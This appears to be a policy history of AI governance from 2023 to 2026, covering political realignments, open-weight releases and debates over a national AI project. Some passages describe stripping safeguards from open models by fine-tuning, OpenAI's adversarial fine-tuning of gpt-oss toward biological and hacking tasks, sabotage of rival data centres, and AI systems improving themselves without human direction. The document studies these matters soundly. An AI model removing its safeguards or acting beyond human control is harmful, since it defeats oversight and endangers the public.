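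Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave three main reasons for choosing Trump, according to *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024). The first was a proposed 25% tax on unrealized capital gains for people with more than $100 million. Andreessen called it "the final straw" and argued that founders would have to keep selling shares in their companies to pay it. The second was Biden's executive order on AI, which Andreessen said would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of large firms. He also claimed that officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had done with nuclear physics. The third was the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency, and *Crypto VCs split on the election* (Axios, 2024) suggests that the two men took this most personally.

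The cartel argument did not describe Biden's order well, because the order's reporting duties applied only to enormous training runs and placed little burden on start-ups. The argument makes more sense as a fear of what might follow. The story about mathematics would justify that fear if it were accurate, but it comes from the investors' own account of a private meeting.

Andreessen later emphasised other causes. In November 2024 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan about alarming White House meetings on AI that spring, and the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* presented these as the reason he endorsed Trump. In January 2025 he told the Hoover Institution that his disillusionment began in 2013, when employees of social media companies started to press for rules on hate speech and misinformation, and that he had started to doubt his old allies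 by 2018 or 2019. All of these may have contributed, but the best evidence of what tipped his decision is the explanation he gave when he endorsed Trump in July 2024, in which he put a tax first.

The firm's later spending partly supports its claim to be non-partisan. According to *New York Times* figures quoted by Common Dreams, after the 2024 election it gave $47.5 million to a cryptocurrency campaign network and $50 million to a pro-AI one. Both networks promote industries the firm invests in, and both back candidates from the two parties. The firm and its founders gave $12 million to Trump's own group, about an eighth of what the two networks received.

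Trump's pledge against Biden's order came seven months before the investors endorsed him, and the platform came eight days before, so they did not talk him into opposing the order. His promise is more likely to have attracted them. Some technology investors were already close to his campaign before the endorsement. David Sacks, another venture capitalist, had hosted a fundraiser that raised $12 million, according to Fortune (2024).

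Trump's victory gave them the power to act on their long-held view that China mattered more than catastrophic risk. He made Sacks his adviser on AI and launched the Action Plan at an event that Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, co-hosted (Washington Examiner, *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*, 2025). *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) credits Sacks with making this view the plan's premise.

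### Elon Musk's words and conduct

Elon Musk changed party and founded an AI company while saying he held the same view of AI's danger, which makes him a useful test of what drives changes of position. In July 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster, because afterwards would be too late. He wanted an agency that would first study the technology and then write rules.

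Elon Musk's company xAI dates from 9 March 2023. About two weeks later he signed that month's open letter calling for a pause. Critics thought he was trying to slow his rivals down while he caught up, and the dates make that plausible. Musk replied that July that he would stop the development of superintelligence if he could, but that nobody was going to stop, so he preferred to take part. That position is coherent, but any latecomer could adopt it without giving anything up. In November 2023, at the British government's AI summit, he asked for an independent "referee" to watch the leading companies, and within days xAI announced its first chatbot, Grok.

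The best evidence that Musk meant what he said is his support for SB 1047. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, days after the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order. On 26 August he still supported the bill, saying it was a tough call, even though many of his new allies, including Andreessen Horowitz, hated it. He had something to gain, because the bill would have bound OpenAI, which he was suing, though it would also have bound his own company, xAI. But if he had simply adopted his new party's opinions, he would have opposed the bill or kept quiet.

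Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election and then led Trump's cost-cutting drive, known as DOGE. He had more access to the president than almost anyone when the administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI and Vance attended the Paris AI summit. If he argued privately for an AI regulator, it had no visible effect. He fell out with Trump in June 2025 over government debt, not AI.

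xAI's conduct in those years fits Musk's warnings badly. The company missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety policy. In July, Grok published antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, and a day later xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, without the kind of safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic normally publish. Researchers at both of those companies criticised it publicly. Later that month xAI did agree to follow the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, though it rejected the rest. In December it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. That law is about transparency and not catastrophe, so the lawsuit does not contradict Musk's call for a safety regulator, but it does show how he responded to a modest rule once it applied to him.

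In 2026 Musk again called for oversight of AI. By then his rocket company, SpaceX, had absorbed xAI, and in September SpaceX joined five other companies in making voluntary commitments to the White House. These were far less demanding than oversight by the agency he had described in 2017. His stated belief about the danger has barely changed in nine years and through two political alliances, so party politics explains it poorly. Party and business interests better explain when he pressed the issue and how much his own company did about it.

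### Republicans who did not follow

The Republican turn was never complete. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 3 June Marjorie Taylor Greene, until then one of Trump's most loyal supporters in Congress, admitted that she had not known the clause was there. She wrote that she was "adamantly OPPOSED" to it and would have voted against the bill, which would have been enough to defeat it.

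Greene had not read the clause when she voted, so regretting the vote was not a change in her view of AI. She objected that the clause violated states' rights, an old conservative principle. She also said nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years, an argument from uncertainty close to the one Yoshua Bengio had been making since 2023.

Hawley had the longest record among the dissenters. He had backed licensing with Blumenthal in 2023, when it was popular in both parties, and he continued to support regulation after his own party turned away from it. He opposed the moratorium and said that states should be free to try different rules. In September 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. His support for regulation lasted after the incentives changed, unlike Altman's and Microsoft's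 support for licensing. Hawley did have incentives of his own, since he had built much of his reputation on attacking large technology companies, and distrust of them was popular with Republican voters. His consistency is good evidence that he believed in restraining those companies, but weaker evidence that he feared AI in particular.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for laws protecting performers, then withdrew her support and proposed deleting the moratorium. The Senate deleted it on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, another Republican, voting to keep it.

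Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the vote to delete it suggests. Cruz voted for deletion once he knew he had lost, and so did others who would have been glad to see the moratorium pass. The earlier resistance is more informative. Seventeen Republican governors had signed a letter against the clause, although Trump's administration wanted it. The governors had state powers to protect, which suggests that politicians' views on who should regulate AI depended on their office as well as their party.

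The administration at first softened its position. Its Action Plan, published three weeks after the vote, proposed withholding federal AI money from states with burdensome rules but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". In September California enacted SB 53. After Republican leaders failed in early December to get preemption into the annual defence bill, Trump acted without Congress.

President Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States on the list would lose access to part of their broadband funding. Agencies could also make other grants depend on a promise not to enforce such laws. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so Trump relied on lawsuits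 and funding conditions while asking his advisers to draft a law for Congress. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump said might force models to give false answers. It also told the commerce secretary to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information, a category that could be stretched to cover California's SB 53.

The draft law was to exempt state rules on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Child safety had been among Blackburn's main concerns, so the child safety exemption was probably a concession to people like her. Nothing that happened between July and December looks like a response to what AI systems could do. The White House increased the pressure on states after Congress had twice refused to do so.

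### Britain and the European Union

An election may explain the American turn, but governments of other parties made similar moves. Britain's Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak also founded the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models, but he did not rush to legislate. The Labour Party's manifesto of June 2024 went further, promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models.

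Labour won the election and did not introduce the bill. On 13 January 2025 Prime Minister Keir Starmer launched a plan to use AI for economic growth, and said that Britain would test and understand the technology before regulating it. In February his government, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris statement, objecting that it was too vague about global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Three days after Vance's speech, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

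Renaming Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute changed its work less than the new name suggested. The institute had always concentrated on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it continued to test frontier models. The government's failure to introduce an AI bill was a bigger change, because Labour had promised the bill to voters seven months before Starmer's plan. Starmer changed position because his centre-left government badly needed economic growth and wanted American investment, not because Trump's complaints about left-wing bias had persuaded him.

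The European Union had gone furthest in regulating AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. In September 2024, in a report to the European Commission, former European Central Bank head Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. On the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, a decision it must have made before hearing him.

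In July 2025, more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission to delay the AI Act for two years. A spokesman replied that there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. It called this simplification and pointed out that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission when it proposed both the Act and the delay, so a change of leader cannot explain the shift.

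These cases weaken the partisan explanation but don't rule it out. Governments of the left, the right and a coalition of the centre all turned towards growth, which suggests a shared cause, most likely slow growth and the fear of missing out on a wave of investment. Draghi's report and Starmer's plan both came before Trump took office. But the three governments were not independent of one another. Vance's threat over American technology companies gave Europeans a reason to soften their rules whatever they believed, so an American election could put commercial pressure on Brussels and London.

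Partisanship explains the distinctive features of the American turn better than economic competition does. Britain shelved a promise, and the EU postponed some duties while keeping its law. Only the United States revoked its existing rules on a new president's first day, described them as left-wing ideology and later threatened its own states. Economic competition can explain why all three wanted fewer burdens on companies, but not why Trump's first complaint about Biden's order was censorship.

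Britain has since changed its emphasis again under the same governing party. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Labour's new prime minister, called on all nations to agree that humans must keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. His language is much closer to Sunak's at Bletchley Park than to Starmer's in January 2025. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so the bill that Labour promised in 2024 is still pending.

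## Reversals on open weights, 2023–2026

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of its best model, while OpenAI had not published the weights of a large language model since GPT-2. By October 2026 both companies had published weaker models and kept their strongest ones closed. Over the same period the US government went from worrying about open weights to encouraging them, as long as they came from American companies.

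### What a developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner, even one inside the United States, could use its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Nobody can switch off published weights this way, because each copy works without the developer. In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had meant only for approved researchers. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating.

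People who download a model can remove its safeguards by further training. Gade, Lermen and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 in 2023 for less than $200. The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that the developer cannot see what people who download them do with the model or cut off their access.

Open weights also let outsiders examine a model for flaws that its developer missed or hid. Users can keep their data on their own machines, and no single company decides who may use the model. Much of the dispute is about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and the answer may differ by field. A software company can send out a security fix overnight, but a new vaccine takes months even when scientists know how to make it.

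### Meta, 2024–2026

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. In an accompanying letter, "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial versions of Unix. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that large institutions could use their greater computing power to check bad actors running the same models. He thought closing American models would not keep them from China, because spies could steal the weights. He also wrote that publishing the models cost Meta little revenue, since it did not sell access to them, and that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

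A year later Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He also reported that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves slowly. Nolan (2025) described the letter as a shift that might lead Meta to publish less. But Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed qualitatively and release seemed irresponsible. His position had been conditional all along, although his July 2024 letter barely indicated this.

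Meta's place in the market had also changed. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new lab. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 without its weights. Apart from a private preview for selected partners, it was available only in Meta's own products, an arrangement Fortune (2026) considered even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. The Next Web (2026) thought the "more candid reading" of the decision to withhold the weights was commercial, since a company trying to catch up does not want to give competitors its designs.

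Later events support that reading. On 10 August Meta published the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to do the same for Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). It published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October. If the first Muse Spark had been too dangerous to publish in April, its more capable successor should have been more dangerous. The reason Zuckerberg gave in August was that the new laboratory was now "up and running". Meta may also have needed the time for tests and safeguards, though he did not cite this.

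Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the October model's size as 816 billion parameters, with 42 billion active at a time. The model can run on two desktop computers, so people can use it without Meta or a cloud company knowing who they are. Meta gave it extra safety training and found that it met the company's own thresholds for release. The extra training is only modestly reassuring, given how cheaply Gade and colleagues removed Llama 2's safeguards.

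Meta had stronger models by then. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 in September without saying whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). It also decided to keep a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Wang explained that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*), though it had done so in July 2024. Meta had gone back to publishing weights, but not those of its best models, so the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) is accurate.

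Another possible motive is an exemption in the EU's AI Act, which Kitson links to the release. The Act spares open-source models some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption may have mattered for Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters and a permissive licence. It is a weaker explanation for Muse Spark Open, because the exemption requires a free and open licence and that model's licence limits commercial use.

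### Who should have AI, and who holds the weights

Zuckerberg's general view barely changed while Meta's practice went back and forth. In a *Wall Street Journal* article of 28 July 2026, he asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or would empower everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Semafor contrasted his article with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support that month for slowing frontier development.

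He developed the argument in Meta's essay of 10 August, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wrote that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would win cases they deserved to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everybody repair their systems. He concluded that safety depends on a balance of power, and that the greatest danger would come from leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves.

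The analogy fails where attack is much easier than defence, as in Bostrom's example of the engineered microorganism. For biology, Zuckerberg proposes controlling the physical materials, speeding up the approval of cures and changing course if harmful cases appear. Waiting for harm before changing course is risky with open weights, because the weights will already have been released.

None of this commits Meta to publishing every model. Most of the essay is about giving billions of people free access to AI agents, which a company can do without releasing the weights. On weights, it promises only to "resume releasing some open source models". Kitson contrasts the secrecy around Muse Wonder with Zuckerberg's remark on a podcast that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. The two are compatible if Meta lets the public use Muse Wonder. But people who depend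 on a hosted agent can lose access quickly, as Anthropic's customers did in June. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's information, but that would not stop Meta, or a government, from switching the agent off.

In the terms of the advocacy coalition framework, Zuckerberg kept his policy core, the goal of spreading power, and changed a secondary aspect, the means of doing it. In 2024 he relied mainly on published weights, and by 2026 he relied mainly on cheap access to Meta's own service. He also announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each model against them, because he did not think he should decide alone. He controls the company, so this limits his authority only if the directors are willing to overrule him.

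### What DeepSeek proved

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a month after OpenAI released the full version of o1. R1's licence let anyone use, change or sell it. DeepSeek also described its training method, so other laboratories could repeat it.

R1 proved that American companies could not keep this level of ability out of public hands by withholding their own weights, which made arguments for secrecy that depended on a long American lead much weaker. R1 did not prove that frontier AI was cheap, although many investors briefly thought so. The widely quoted figure of $5.6 million covered the final training run of an earlier model on which DeepSeek had built R1, and left out staff, failed experiments and the purchase of chips. R1 also left open whether publishing weights was safe, since a year without a disaster from R1 is weak evidence about the safety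 of a far more capable model.

Most prominent people took R1 as support for what they already thought. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wrote that open models were overtaking proprietary ones, and that this mattered more than any Chinese victory over America. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with existing trends, and that the United States should tighten chip export controls. Both readings were consistent with the facts and suited the speaker's employer. Sam Altman, unusually, criticised his own company's practice.

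### OpenAI returns to open weights

In 2023, Ilya Sutskever said that OpenAI's early openness had been a mistake. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would publish some weights. Altman answered that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. In the same session, he said OpenAI would have a smaller lead than in earlier years.

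Altman risked little by making this remark to an audience that liked open models, but it is better evidence of a change because OpenAI acted on it. After two delays, the second of which he attributed to safety tests, OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025. The larger had 117 billion parameters and performed nearly as well on standard tests as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models. Altman had never said that OpenAI should publish its best work, and the company did not release the weights of its new flagship, GPT-5, when it launched the model two days later.

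OpenAI tested gpt-oss for what others might do with the model once the company no longer controlled it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI acted as a well-funded attacker and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it to use a web browser on tasks related to creating biological threats, and to solve hacking exercises in which a program must break into a practice system and find hidden text. The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it slightly increased the biological capabilities available and did not advance hacking capabilities.

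This is a more useful test than measuring how often a model refuses harmful requests, because it estimates what a determined user could do after removing the refusals. But methods for getting more out of a model keep improving while the weights stay public, so an estimate made in August 2025 may be too low a year later. Comparing new models with existing open ones can also let the accepted level of danger rise in small steps. If each developer accepts a model 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous one already published, ten such decisions raise the danger by 63%.

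### From concern to encouragement in Washington

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden recognised that open weights could bring substantial benefits but warned of "substantial security risks", including the removal of safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to study the matter. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) reported on 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government not to restrict open models for now, but to monitor them and be ready to act if the risks grew.

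The NTIA's advice came before both Trump's election and R1, so neither can explain why Washington stopped leaning towards restrictions. Trump's Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly, but called for a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. R1 and the Chinese models that followed it probably explain this emphasis, since they gave the government reason to worry about whose models the rest of the world would use, and not only about misuse.

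By July 2026 companies feared that the administration might change course. On 24 July Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and others signed a letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, amid speculation about curbs to address both security risks and the popularity of Chinese systems (Chow 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). Eleven days later the White House showed companies its plan for voluntary testing of advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that open models would be exempt. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reported that the plan covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that officials could add open ones later if their abilities jumped.

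Oddly, the exemption means that officials examine closed models, which a company could still withdraw, but not open ones, which nobody can recall once they are released. The exemption makes sense only while American open models stay well behind closed ones, and that condition is useful only if the government can notice a jump in their capabilities before release. Outsiders could not check how it would do so, because the administration had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*).

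Washington treats Chinese open models differently from American ones. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October the government had neither banned them nor put their makers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign firms. Instead, it took narrower steps, such as bans on government purchases, and supported American competitors. Private companies could still use the Chinese models.

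The encouragement of open weights in 2025 had therefore become more selective, but it had not turned into a general restriction. It is less clear how much priority the administration gives open-weight AI. In August the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security, according to Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The software industry was still nervous at the end of the year. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models, according to Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

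### Does market position explain the moves?

A company that is behind its competitors usually has less to lose by publishing its weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that open weights bring a developer $100 million a year in outside improvements, easier hiring and goodwill. If it has the best model and could sell access for $1 billion, it would lose far more than it gained by publishing. If five better models are on sale and a similar one is free, it might earn only $30 million from sales, so it would gain more by publishing. Publishing also forces competitors to cut their prices.

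| Date | Move | Market position |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta publishes its best model | Behind OpenAI; earns its money from advertising |
| July 2025 | Meta warns that it may withhold some models | Further behind after Llama 4; spending heavily to catch up |
| August 2025 | OpenAI publishes gpt-oss | Among the leaders; about to launch GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | Meta withholds Muse Spark | Closing the gap |
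| August 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Glimmer and promises a larger model | Still behind OpenAI and Anthropic |
| October 2026 | Meta publishes Muse Spark Open and withholds Muse Wonder | Has a stronger model in reserve |

The April decision fits the rule well. Independent tests then showed Meta catching up with the leaders, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Fortune (2026) reported that in July an updated Muse Spark still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on one coding measure. A month later, Meta went back to open releases. OpenAI's move also fits if the rule is applied to individual models. A leading company can openly release a model weaker than the ones it sells, and so compete with free Chinese models without giving away its main product.

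Positions on distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, divide in the same way. In his August essay, Zuckerberg defends it as the freedom to learn from anything one can observe. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the government for help against it, according to Ars Technica. Copying benefits a company that is catching up at the expense of the companies ahead of it.

Meta's warning of July 2025 fits the simple rule less well, because Meta was further behind than a year earlier and should have favored more openness. Meta may have been acting on the position it expected to reach after its spending, and the closed release of April 2026 supports that. But an explanation that can use either a company's current rank or the rank it hopes to reach can fit almost any decision. Anthropic is a clearer exception. It was well behind OpenAI in 2023 and published no weights, partly because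 it sold access to its models and partly because it thought publishing them was dangerous.

How a company makes money therefore predicts its position better than its rank does. Nvidia dominates its own market and supports open weights because anyone who runs a model needs chips. Microsoft rents out computing power and signed the July 2026 letter too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which all charge for access to their best models, were missing from the first list of signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI signed later, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*. By then it had open models of its own, and the letter did not oblige anyone to publish more.

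Researchers with no model to sell disagree as sharply as the companies do. Geoffrey Hinton, after leaving Google, compared publishing the weights of large models to letting people buy nuclear weapons at an electronics shop. Seger and colleagues (2023), writing for the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some future models might be too risky to publish, and that developers could get many of the benefits by giving outside researchers supervised access. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), led by academics at Princeton and Stanford, were more favourable to open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They found that most studies of misuse had not measured how much an open model adds to the danger from existing tools such as web search. Their finding concerned the models of the time and Seger and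 colleagues were worried about later ones, so both could be right.

The Allen Institute for AI, whose researchers had helped to withhold the larger versions of GROVER in 2019, changed its practice even though it had no sales at stake. In 2024 it published a language model, OLMo, with its training data and code so that scientists could study how such models learn. Anyone could already download several models of similar ability, so keeping OLMo private would have protected very little.

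## Changing views of a national AI project, 2021–2026

In May 2024 a think tank led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, published a plan for American "strategic victory" in technology. Ten months later Schmidt co-wrote a paper warning against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. People use "national AI project" to mean four different things, and whether Schmidt had changed his mind depends on which one is meant.

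Public funding means the state pays for research, data or computing power. Under state direction, private laboratories still build the models, but officials set priorities or terms of use. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was over terms of use. State ownership means the state holds shares in the laboratories, with or without enough votes to control them. A secret crash programme gathers the best researchers and equipment at one guarded site to reach a goal before an enemy does, as the original Manhattan Project did. Someone can consistently want public funding and fear a secret crash programme.

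### Schmidt's record before 2025

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It asked the government to double civilian spending on AI research every year, reaching $32 billion in 2026, and to bring advanced chip-making back to America. The commission wanted public money and better coordination, but did not propose a state laboratory or a race to AGI.

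Schmidt then founded a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work. Robert Work, who had led the commission with him, was on its board, according to TFiR's *Dr. Eric Schmidt Launches Special Competitive Studies Project*. *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy* compares the think tank's plan for "strategic victory" with a more famous essay published a month later, and concludes that mainstream discussion in Washington was already moving in the essay's direction.

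### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the 165-page essay "Situational Awareness" after OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. In its fourth chapter, "The Project", he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, arguing that no start-up could handle superintelligence. He left the project's legal form open and suggested that it might be a joint venture between the AI labs, the cloud companies and the government.

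The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* says this is hard to reconcile with his statement in the same essay that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry". But "almost never" allows for exceptions, and he thought superintelligence was one. His position was conditional, and he expected the condition to be met within four years.

That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar project its top recommendation. The Washington Times (2024) quoted its call for Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. According to MeriTalk, this was one of 32 recommendations, and the Pentagon was to give the project a high priority. That meant a "DX" rating, which moves a project's orders to the front of suppliers' queues, and long-term contracts for AI and data-centre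 companies. Despite the Manhattan Project comparison, the commission was asking for public funding and state direction of private firms rather than a secret government laboratory.

One objection to both proposals is that AI does not resemble the atomic bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* asks which hard step the US government could stop China from reproducing. The software that helps a model work through long tasks is a poor candidate because a few engineers can build it. Advanced chips are a better candidate, but the government can restrict them without running a laboratory.

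Spying is another difficulty. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. It treats this as a reason for the state to step in and secure the work, and draws on a year of research into how to do so. Schmidt and his co-authors cited the same weakness to argue that a state project would fail.

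### Why a Manhattan Project might provoke an attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) set out that argument in March. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Alexandr Wang was still running Scale AI at the time.

One argument about national AI projects is based on what rival states would fear. A state that built a superintelligence could use it to dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. China would therefore have reason to stop an American project whether or not it expected the project to succeed, and America would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

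Next they argue that stopping a national AI project is fairly easy. A rival could begin by spying, then bribe insiders or use hackers to spoil a training run without being noticed. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the project would still be exposed to spies and hackers. Many of the top researchers America would need are Chinese nationals.

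A government that expected rivals to sabotage its AI project before completion would not start it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists but has to be maintained. They say each side should know how the other would escalate, build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from terrorists, and accept inspections so that rivals don't attack data centres that only run chatbots.

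The rival's choice comes down to a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that the project, if left alone, ends in domination or loss of control, and *L* the rival's loss if it does. Let *s* be the probability that an attack prevents this, and *C* the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack is worthwhile for the rival if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*.

With the invented values *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.4, *L* = 100 and *C* = 10, the left side is 20 and the rival attacks. If the project's owner keeps copies of the model in several places and *s* falls to 0.2, the left side is 8 and the rival does not attack. The stand-off therefore depends on conditions that either side can change.

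Attacking may be far riskier than the argument assumes. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that Aschenbrenner wanted nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on American data centres. If China believed that threat, it would be deterred from attacking them. That would leave covert sabotage, which is a weak deterrent because the target may not be able to tell it from an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which helps to hide an attack. But a government that mistakes sabotage for an accident learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It could also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing.

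It is also hard to know when to attack, because a training run that will produce a superintelligence looks much like one that will not, whereas a missile launch is obvious. The paper proposes inspections, possibly by AI systems that could check a site without revealing its secrets, though it acknowledges that using AI this way is speculative. Sabotage may only buy time. Its authors do not expect the stand-off to last for decades, and they hope states will use it to agree on verification.

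The paper is also unfair to the commission, which had asked for contracts and priority ratings. The paper instead describes a desert compound, easy to see by satellite, where the government would send the country's AI chips. If the danger comes from one country getting far ahead, the paper's argument applies equally to private companies in that country, and the paper says that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are under way. The argument would also apply to the lead that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants for a coalition of democracies. A narrower claim survives these objections, which is that a government that announces a race for permanent supremacy gives its rivals a new reason to interfere.

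### Was Wang consistent?

On 21 January 2025, six weeks before the paper came out, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America must win the AI war". *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Wang wanted the government to invest more in AI and change what it spent the money on. The accompanying letter on Scale AI's website asks for more spending on computing power and data, cheaper energy, and federal standards for testing frontier models, but not for a state laboratory. In Doha on 23 February, Wang again described AI as a contest that America had to win, according to TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025).

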